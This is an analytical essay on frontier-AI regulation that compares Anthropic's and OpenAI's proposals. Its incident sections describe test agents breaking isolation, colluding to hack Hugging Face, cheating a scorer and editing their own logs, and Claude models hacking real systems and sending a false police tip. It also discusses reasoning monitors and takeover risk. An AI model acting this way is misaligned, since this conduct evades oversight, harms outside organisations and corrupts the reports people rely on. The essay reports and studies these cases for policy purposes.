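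Anthropic discovered the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, the model it held back in the spring, through its own testing rather than through a harmful incident. Amodei wrote that the model proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had become tools of strategic importance. Such tests can show what a model could do for an attacker, but not how likely an attack is, and defenders can use the same skills to repair flaws first. Supporters of regulation can point out that Anthropic had a model it considered too dangerous to sell widely, and opponents can reply that it held the model back although no law required it to.

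### The breach of Hugging Face

The incident that changed most minds began as a test of hacking skill, in which OpenAI gave difficult problems to many AI agents, models that work through many-step tasks with little supervision. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline, but they got around both restrictions, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face between July 10 and July 13, 2026. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

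OpenAI invited two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could disguise the cheating, and some altered the records of their own actions. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

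The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. They also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, and Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal.

OpenAI was slow to detect what its agents were doing. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 started the investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents, about a week after the main intrusion and almost eight weeks after the first warning sign.

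On other projects, OpenAI already used software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious plans, but nobody had switched on such monitoring for these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

The breach shows that agents can cooperate to attack an outside organisation without instructions from anyone, and that a leading developer may not notice. It is much weaker evidence about the products that customers use, because OpenAI had removed many of its usual safeguards for the test. When OpenAI later ran the same problems with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. The agents also showed no sign of wanting power beyond what they thought would help them pass. About 93% of the problems they discussed were among the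 22% that no OpenAI model had ever solved, which suggests that teaching models to give up is part of the remedy.

Some agents refused to take part, and one noted that the hacking was "clearly unethical", but this is only mildly comforting because the attack went ahead without them. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of METR's report, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Cotra had seen the records and her judgement was considered, but it is hard to treat as a measurement because nobody has defined what would count as halfway to a takeover.

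OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation, restricted it to a single week of the agents' activity and let three researchers into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. There were too many records for the researchers to read themselves, so they had one of the models that had taken part in the attack analyse them. METR's chief scientist called the model's analysis "very credulous". The basic facts are still fairly secure because Hugging Face published its own account. Less is certain about the weeks before, which only OpenAI has examined in full.

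### Anthropic's own incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 hacking tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* gives the details. Anthropic and its testing partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In the worst case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. The earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. One of the three models realised that its target was real and stopped, while another considered the possibility but reasoned that it wasn't.

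In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* reports that it was discovered only in August. The model tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but faulty test software kept it going, and it read one person's private information on somebody else's computer. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

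The October disclosures, which prompted the White House's instruction on reporting, concerned milder behaviour. Claude models had submitted the visa forms and the false murder tip, run commands on a university's server and got past a website's data-use agreement. The police system marked the tip as junk, so it never reached a detective, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが"軽微な違反"をやりたい放題*. Anthropic notified the police on October 8, a day before it published its findings. It considered the effects minor and cut off internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its safeguards worked.

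The October cases are weak evidence of danger but better evidence of poor supervision. Filing incomplete visa applications is more a nuisance than a danger. But nearly all of the real applications went out in August, after Anthropic had started reviewing its records for unintended behaviour, although at first it looked mainly at hacking tests.

Critics are right that few incidents have caused serious harm so far. But at Hugging Face, the harm was small because the agents were looking for information about a scoring program, which happened to be of little value to anyone else, not because anyone stopped them from taking something worse. In most of these cases, the developer discovered the problem weeks or months later, often by searching old records after another company had been embarrassed.

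### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 eventually signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers argued that society may need the option to slow AI development while it deals with new risks, but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that no tools exist for slowing everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

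The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the letter as a request to prepare for future coordination without changing the pace now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. It does not ask for a law either. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and connected this with the government's recent restrictions on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Another likely reason is that so many employees of competing companies would not have signed a more specific request.

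Amodei's September essay went further. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned that week with a warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and a member of the company's safety team had left two weeks earlier. In August, Anthropic had raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the risk that its models would go seriously wrong. The essay's case for binding rules, together with what Amodei added in November, has three premises.

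### Premise one: capabilities are outrunning safeguards

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for thinking so. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones with less and less human work. He writes that this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and that it could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the Hugging Face breach. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities might use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

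Pachocki, of OpenAI, similarly wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The claim that safeguards are behind is well supported, because the companies' own reports show how late they noticed what their models had done. Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months has much weaker support, because he offers no calculation for it and assumes that abilities will grow while behaviour stays as bad as it was in July. Behaviour could improve, as OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests, or it could become harder to detect. Outsiders also cannot check much of the claim about faster progress. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make it difficult to tell whether a slowdown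 was working.

Amodei also thinks a slowdown would achieve more now than in 2023. The pause proposed then made little sense, in his view, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible, but it depends on companies using the time that way.

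Some critics distrust the focus on future catastrophe. When the 2023 letter appeared, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell objected that it dwelt on hypothetical threats and ignored the harm AI was already doing. Their objection is weaker now that agents have broken into real companies, but it still applies to how lawmakers spend their time. Congress may not pass many AI laws, and a statute on catastrophic risk would not help someone who was refused a loan by a faulty algorithm. Amodei's June essay discusses jobs and government surveillance at length, but the safety rules he proposes would not cover them.

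### Premise two: no company can slow down alone

Competition may lead companies to move faster than any of them would like. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

Suppose that two companies, A and B, compete for a market worth $100 billion. Each can either wait six months to finish its safety work or race ahead without it. If both do the same thing, they split the market equally. If only one races, it takes $80 billion and leaves $20 billion. But each company that races adds a 10% chance of an accident that would cost both companies $200 billion each, which is an expected loss of $20 billion for each of them. After subtracting these losses, the companies can expect the following amounts,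 in billions of dollars:

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| A races | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B waits, A gets 60 by racing and 50 by waiting. If B races, A gets 10 by racing and nothing by waiting. So A should race whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Each ends up with 10, although each could have had 50 if both had waited.

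A law can change this by fining companies that race. With a fine of $20 billion, A would gain only $40 billion by racing alone and would lose $10 billion if both raced, so waiting would be better whether or not the other company raced. Any fine above $10 billion would be enough in this example. The state acts' penalties of $1 million to $3 million would be too small to change A's choice.

The result also depends on how much of an accident's cost the companies expect to bear. Racing brings a company an extra $30 billion in sales, whatever its rival does. A company that expected to pay more than that for accidents caused by its own racing would wait even without a safety law. But most of the cost of a catastrophe would fall on other people, unless courts made the developer pay.

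Companies may also be less trapped than the example suggests, because they deal with each other repeatedly and can respond to what the others do. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in the New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the outcome depends on factors including the size of the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control. Under some conditions, each side would prefer to pause but fears that the other will cheat. Proof that the other side is waiting would then be more useful than a fine. Amodei's first step, placing outside evaluators permanently inside each company, could supply some of that proof.

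It is possible for an AI company to slow down alone. Companies control their own release dates, as Sacks pointed out in September, and two have already slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused some training after the breach, including a pause of just over two weeks for its GPT-6 Astra model. As of mid-September, its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve its alignment work, and Amodei said that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on more capable ones.

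These delays set the companies back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and a delay that long would use up half of a three-month lead. But the delays are also short. OpenAI released Astra in early September, less than two months after the breach. Outsiders also cannot easily check how long a delay was, because they do not know when training would otherwise have begun.

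The premise is more convincing if it means that no company will slow down by much, or for long, while its rivals carry on. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is many times longer than any delay so far. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that his September essay committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators but not to slowing down alone. He announced a delay in November, so this criticism is partly out of date, but he has not promised to keep waiting if no other company follows.

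AI companies that all want to slow down may need the government's help even if they do it by agreement among themselves instead of through a law. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei has asked the government for an exemption.

### Premise three: voluntary promises can be withdrawn

In 2025, Amodei warned in the *New York Times* that companies might have less reason to be open as their models became more powerful. In November 2026 he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

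Some of the evidence comes from his own company. In September the *Financial Times* revealed that Anthropic had withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators in, but thezvi argues that the evaluators have less than the employee-like access the companies promised, largely because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. When OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, the company said nothing publicly until Reuters reported it. OpenAI replied that the industry had no clear standard for when to disclose such incidents.

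Few of these cases are clearly broken promises. In most, a company decided for itself how much to share, and the decision served its interests. They still support the argument for binding rules, because a voluntary system works least well when a company has something embarrassing to report.

Amodei, however, has long argued that a company can improve its rivals' conduct by example, because good practices attract staff and customers. He calls this a "race to the top". Altman's promise to admit evaluators, made on the day Amodei announced his own, is some evidence for the theory. But a rival can copy a promise without keeping it, and setting an example does not influence a company that does not care about its reputation for safety.

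### Does it follow that the law must bind everyone?

Amodei concludes that regulating every American frontier company would be the most effective way to slow the pace, because the rules would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes this passage and objects that such rules would favour large established companies, a suspicion Trump shares. The second premise does imply that the rules need wide coverage, because if a law bound only company A in the example, B would race and collect 60, and A would get nothing.

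American law does not reach Chinese laboratories, so Amodei's third step is to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He compares a possible limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering ordinary questions. Evaluators inside American companies would partly solve this problem in the United States, but nobody has an equivalent for China.

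Competitive pressure and unreliable promises could justify a duty to report incidents, a safety test before release or a limit on the speed of development, and the choice depends on how dangerous the models are. A government that accepted only the evidence about late detection would have good reason to require monitoring and reporting, but it would need to believe something closer to Amodei's forecast before it slowed the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation that would let it continue under outside supervision and at a limited speed.

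## What would the companies' proposed safety rules require?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described in some detail the safety rules they want Congress to pass. Both would require outside testing of the most capable models, but they disagree about what should happen after a bad result. OpenAI's blueprint would still leave the decision to release the model to the developer. Anthropic has proposed three different responses since June, and the latest would let the government stop a model's training.

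### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a federal law published on June 2, builds on the state acts in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules and Congress then adopts the ones they have in common. Developers would publish safety plans, report incidents and protect unreleased model weights, and large ones would hire an outside auditor every year, as Illinois will require from 2028. This is a fairly comfortable starting point for the industry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules, found that the strictest state bills failed and the more modest ones that passed mirror industry practice.

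The main addition is a compulsory test by CAISI, the federal testing body. Once CAISI had the staff and computers to run the tests, developers would have to submit their most capable models before public release. CAISI would examine what each model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, and it could recommend changes. But OpenAI says CAISI should not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by statute, the developer could release the model without penalty.

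OpenAI justifies this caution by arguing that CAISI needs to build its expertise and credibility before it takes on more. Publicity would also give CAISI's advice some force, since a company that ignored a published warning would look very bad in court if the warning came true. The deadline would prevent the queue that Sacks predicted, but it would also let a developer benefit if Congress underfunded CAISI. Unless the deadline were extended whenever a developer was slow to answer questions, the developer could benefit from its own delays too.

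The blueprint gives less attention to what happens inside a company. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically review the company's internal use of powerful models, its monitoring, and its progress towards recursive self-improvement. They would report to CAISI, which could inform policymakers but not intervene. The duty to report incidents covers "deployed models". Less than six weeks after OpenAI wrote this, its agents broke into Hugging Face in the best-known AI incident of the year. Most of the agents ran on a research model that the company did not plan to release, so the proposal, read literally, might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

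In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) analyzed the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, focusing on what Congress would have to decide. Khan notes that the blueprint came out in the same week as Trump's executive order and Altman's meetings with congressional leaders. The blueprint would make testing mandatory, while the order leaves it optional, but neither document lets anyone stop a release, whatever the test results.

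OpenAI may have changed its position since June, when it already wanted compulsory tests. On September 9 it called for mandatory oversight. A week later the *Washington Examiner* reported that its lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. That House bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Support for this power would go beyond OpenAI's June position, but it is unclear whether the company backs that provision.

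### Anthropic's framework

The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would apply to a developer that meets two conditions. Its models must take more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the state acts. It must also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The budget test would cover a well-funded start-up with few customers, which the revenue test in the state acts does not.

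Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three. They would publish the results whenever they released a more capable model, and publish a report on their overall risks every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the company's best models, question its staff and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. The company could stop the evaluator from publishing confidential information, but generally could not restrict what else the evaluator published.

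Some details are stricter than state law. A theft of model weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, and fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic names no percentage, but 1% would be $5 million for a company with $500 million in revenue, compared with California's maximum fine of $1 million. Other details are no stricter. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, as in California, and a loss of control would count as a critical safety incident only if it caused death or injury.

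Anthropic offered lawmakers several options for giving a government agency the power to block models. The agency could act if a developer had not done the required tests and reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time or access, or if the company's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could limit these powers by requiring the agency to go to court, or by forbidding it to act on its own view of the risk.

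Under the last of these limits, the agency could do nothing if its own scientists thought an evaluator was wrong to approve a model, as long as the evaluator was qualified, independent and had enough time. This protects companies from an official with a grudge, but it also makes the whole system depend on the evaluator.

### The leaked draft bill

On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes how the government could stop a model under the bill. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of a disaster that killed or badly hurt more than 50 people or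 did more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, a list that omits automated research, the fourth risk in the framework.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about the draft. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. The claim about stopping models rests on a clause that would bar every other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. In June, the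 Commerce Department made Anthropic take two models offline with only a letter.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced with objections. Cimino wrote that the draft would leave the government's export controls and other national-security powers in place. If so, officials could still do what they did in June, but they would again have to rely on export law, which is awkward to use for this purpose.

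Cimino defended the court's role by comparing it to how American law handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply a meaningful standard before anyone uses that power, though not one so high that nobody ever could. thezvi replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He added that Cimino's own example is close to this, because a judge can order a workplace danger to stop before hearing from the employer.

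thezvi has the better of this argument, mainly because the two possible mistakes have such different costs. If an agency wrongly halts a model for two weeks, the company loses two weeks of sales, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading developer. If a court takes two weeks to halt a model that is helping someone build a biological weapon, it may be too late. A short emergency order that lapses unless a judge confirms it would limit the first cost without accepting the second. Anthropic had listed almost exactly this option in its June framework.

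The size of the trigger is a separate problem. Cimino pointed out that the figures of $1 billion and 50 people come from California law, and conceded that it was probably time to reconsider them. California uses them to help define the risks that a company must plan for and report on, whereas Anthropic's draft would make them the condition for stopping a model and would also require the harm to be imminent. That requirement could exclude most of the worst risks of frontier AI, which are very large but fairly unlikely in any one year. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 2% chance of enabling an attack within a year that would cause $80 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1.6 billion, well above the trigger, but a judge could reasonably find that such an unlikely attack is not imminent.

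thezvi also complained that an incident like the one at Hugging Face would not trigger anything under the draft. This is right about blocking but probably wrong about reporting. Cimino wrote that Anthropic had added a duty to report when a model breaks out of its test environment and gets into outside systems, which is what happened there. Anthropic had also added a power for the court to halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, which thezvi accepted as a big improvement.

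### The five principles of November 30

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei went much further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines five principles for legislation but is not a bill. Cimino had explained in October that some of the ideas were so new that Anthropic had not yet worked out how to turn them into law.

The rules would apply to companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). They would work as follows:

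1. A developer would have to assess the risks before it starts training a new frontier model and before it uses one internally, as well as before release. It would have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. The government, or private organisations with a government licence, would test models. Officials could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, following a defined procedure.
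3. Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's.
4. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future frontier models.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures that a model must have at each one. It could block a model that crossed a threshold without them.

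Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that still summarises the principles closely, notes that the fifth principle is not limited to models that pose an imminent risk. Imminent risk is the hardest thing that the Commerce Department would have had to prove under the October draft. Without that requirement, the agency would only have to show that a model had a certain capability and lacked a certain safeguard, and a test could establish both. Amodei suggests CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, for the job.

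The first principle worries thezvi because a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little. He points out that Anthropic wrote a document to comply with California's SB 53 but kept a separate safety policy. Outside auditors might help, but only if they can send back an inadequate report.

The third principle addresses a weakness that the Hugging Face breach exposed. Evaluators who arrive shortly before a release see what the company has prepared for them. If they had been working inside OpenAI with access to its systems, they could have looked through the test records in late May, when one of the company's teams first noticed an agent reaching the internet, instead of in late July. Amodei models this principle on bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest American banks all year.

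Early results suggest that this kind of access is useful. METR began assessing Anthropic under an October agreement and reported in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Outsiders previously had little way to check Amodei's claims about faster progress. But access does not ensure that problems get fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023, so bank examiners knew about many of its problems but had not made it fix them in time.

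### What a waiting period would do

The fourth principle is the most unusual because it would limit how a company uses its own model without stopping the company from selling it. Suppose a developer finishes a new model on March 1. With a 60-day wait, its researchers would have to keep using the previous model to write code and run experiments until April 30. They could study the new model in the meantime, and exceptions would probably let them use it for safety and security work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

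In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much waiting periods for new AI models would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, they found that a 60-day wait would delay ASI by about four months, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are longer than the waits themselves, presumably because each new generation of models has to wait. They are still short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

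These figures depend on a speculative model of how AI research speeds up, so the exact number of days means little. The reasoning behind them is convincing, though, and it sits awkwardly with Amodei's claim in September that slowing down could gain an extra year or two. A wait of 60 to 90 days would gain only a fraction of that. It could still be worth having if evaluators used the time to find problems that the developer then had to fix, but most of the benefit would then come from the power to block.

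The rule would also be easy to evade unless Congress drafted it carefully. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it. If registering an early checkpoint could start the 60-day period, a company could register one 60 days before it finished training and avoid any delay. It could also avoid the rule by making each new model only slightly better than the last, so that none was "significantly" more capable.

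annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers fairly neat answers to both problems. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact set of weights, and nobody could use that version for anything except safety testing until the period had passed. The test for whether the rule applies would compare each version with the last model that completed a wait, so a series of small steps would eventually count as a large one. The proposal would not stop the developer from continuing to train, because such a ban would give it a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

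If a developer may sell a new model during the waiting period, engineers at rival companies can buy access to it. The law would have to stop them from using it in their own research, which would be difficult because a rival's engineer asking for help with code looks much like any other customer.

### The proposals side by side

| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
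|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The most capable models; no figure | Over 10^25 operations, and over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Reportedly 10^25 operations | Companies at or near the frontier |
| Who tests | CAISI, plus certified assessors | Developer and an independent evaluator | Developer and evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Government or licensed organisations, plus evaluators inside the company |
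| Main risks | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; self-improvement | Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, automated research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Biology, hacking, loss of control, other national-security risks |
| Who can block | Nobody | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | An agency |
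| On what proof | None would be enough | Missing or flawed tests, or an assessment that finds a significant risk of catastrophe | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Unacceptable risk, or a capability without the required safeguards |
| Training and internal use | Reviews, but no power to stop either | Risk reports cover riskier internal models | A judge can halt internal use | An agency can block both |

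The other large developers have been less specific. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes Amodei's principles as more detailed and more explicit about limits than what OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI have proposed. Hassabis of Google DeepMind has backed an industry body under government supervision. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord, but it does not commit them to letting anyone block a model.

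It is hard to tell what these companies would accept in a statute. Lawmakers can't infer from Meta's political spending which tests it would agree to. Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million of it, which thezvi took as a retreat by opponents of regulation, but a company can cut its political spending for many reasons.

### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a firm with $2 billion a year in revenue, all from AI, trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Before release, testers discover that it can seriously help people attack computer systems. It finds flaws in power-grid control software and writes working programs to exploit them, although a person still has to choose the target and direct the attack. None of the three state acts would treat it as a frontier model, because the firm trained it with less than a third of the computing power needed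 to qualify.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI's role would depend on whether the model counts as one of "the most capable". If Congress took the threshold from the state acts, as OpenAI's approach suggests, CAISI would have no role. If Congress set a threshold based on capabilities, CAISI would test the model and probably recommend stronger safeguards, such as checks on who is using it. The firm could decline to adopt them, publish its reasons and release the model the same day.

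Anthropic's draft bill would probably apply, since the model is above 10^25 operations and the firm's revenue is four times the framework's threshold. An evaluator who thought the risk was imminent would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could go to court. The firm's lawyers would ask the department to show who was about to attack, when, and how anyone knew that the damage would exceed $1 billion. The department could not show this just by proving that the model is good at hacking. The lawyers might add that the draft borrows from California law, whose cyberattack clause covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight. In this case, they would say, a person would be directing the attack. The firm would have a good chance of winning unless officials already knew of a plot.

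The November principles would give the firm much less discretion. If CAISSI had set a threshold for hacking skill and the model had crossed it without the required safeguards, the agency could block the release without identifying an attacker or estimating the damage. It could also stop the firm from using the model internally. It is less clear whether the firm would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the model in its research. That rule covers frontier models that are significantly more capable, and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations might be dangerously good at hacking without being more capable than other models overall.

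The administration's voluntary review is aimed at this kind of danger, because the NSA's director sets the threshold by a model's hacking skill rather than by computing power. But the firm would have to volunteer for the review. If it did, officials could study the model for up to 30 days, and selected companies could use the head start to repair their systems. Nobody could forbid the release under the June order, but the firm couldn't rule out a letter from the Commerce Department like the one Anthropic received.

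### Measuring dangerous capabilities

All these rules assume that testers can tell how dangerous a model is, and both companies admit that the methods are immature. Anthropic calls frontier AI evaluation a young discipline, and OpenAI writes that policymakers cannot reliably measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In the example, testers might report that the model broke into 60 of 100 practice networks, but nobody knows how to convert that result into a probability of a billion-dollar attack.

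Results also depend heavily on how testers set up the test. ChatGPT's standard setup made a hundredfold difference when OpenAI reran the Hugging Face problems, so a regulator could have found similar systems alarming or fairly safe, depending on which version it examined. Both companies would judge a model mainly as customers get it, with its safeguards in place. This is fair for a commercial release, but it would miss the danger if someone stole the weights and removed the safeguards, or if the developer switched them off for its own experiments. A good statute would require testing models both with and without their safeguards.

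Thresholds would also need frequent revision. Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's abilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. At the cybersecurity rate, AI's hacking ability would more than double between the six-monthly reports in Anthropic's framework, and would grow about fivefold between its yearly reviews of which developers to cover. Fist and colleagues want the government to specify the level at which automated AI research becomes dangerous before it tries to slow anyone down. They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, but they think preparation is worthwhile either way.

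The lack of agreed measures is a serious problem for the October draft, which would require a forecast of harm that no current test can provide. It is less serious for the fifth November principle, under which an agency could choose a crude measure, such as success on a fixed set of practice networks, and improve it later. A crude threshold will sometimes block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. Most safety rules, including speed limits, have this fault, and legislators usually accept it when the alternative is to wait for an accident.

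### Who pays the evaluator

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the October draft would let developers pay evaluators directly, provided that the payment did not depend on the findings. Developers could not pay for a favorable finding, but evaluators would still have a reason to please them in order to be hired again. Credit rating agencies worked on similar terms before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and many top-rated securities turned out to be close to worthless.

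Anthropic's June framework warns against "evaluator shopping", in which developers choose lenient evaluators. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign good ones to developers at random, with their pay coming from a common industry fund. Random assignment would work best, because evaluators could not win more work by being lenient. But in October, Cimino wrote that Anthropic was still thinking through how to prevent evaluator shopping. thezvi objected that an evaluator chosen by the laboratory would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it.

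Hot Air makes the broader accusation that the likely evaluators are independent of Anthropic in name only, because they share funders, friends and the effective altruism movement with the company. The field is small, and many of its researchers have moved between laboratories and non-profits. But Hot Air cites no case of an evaluator treating Anthropic leniently, and METR's recent report supported an uncomfortable claim about how fast the company's models are improving. The overlap is a good reason to require the disclosures and cooling-off periods that Anthropic's framework suggests, but not to do without evaluators, because companies would then be checking themselves.

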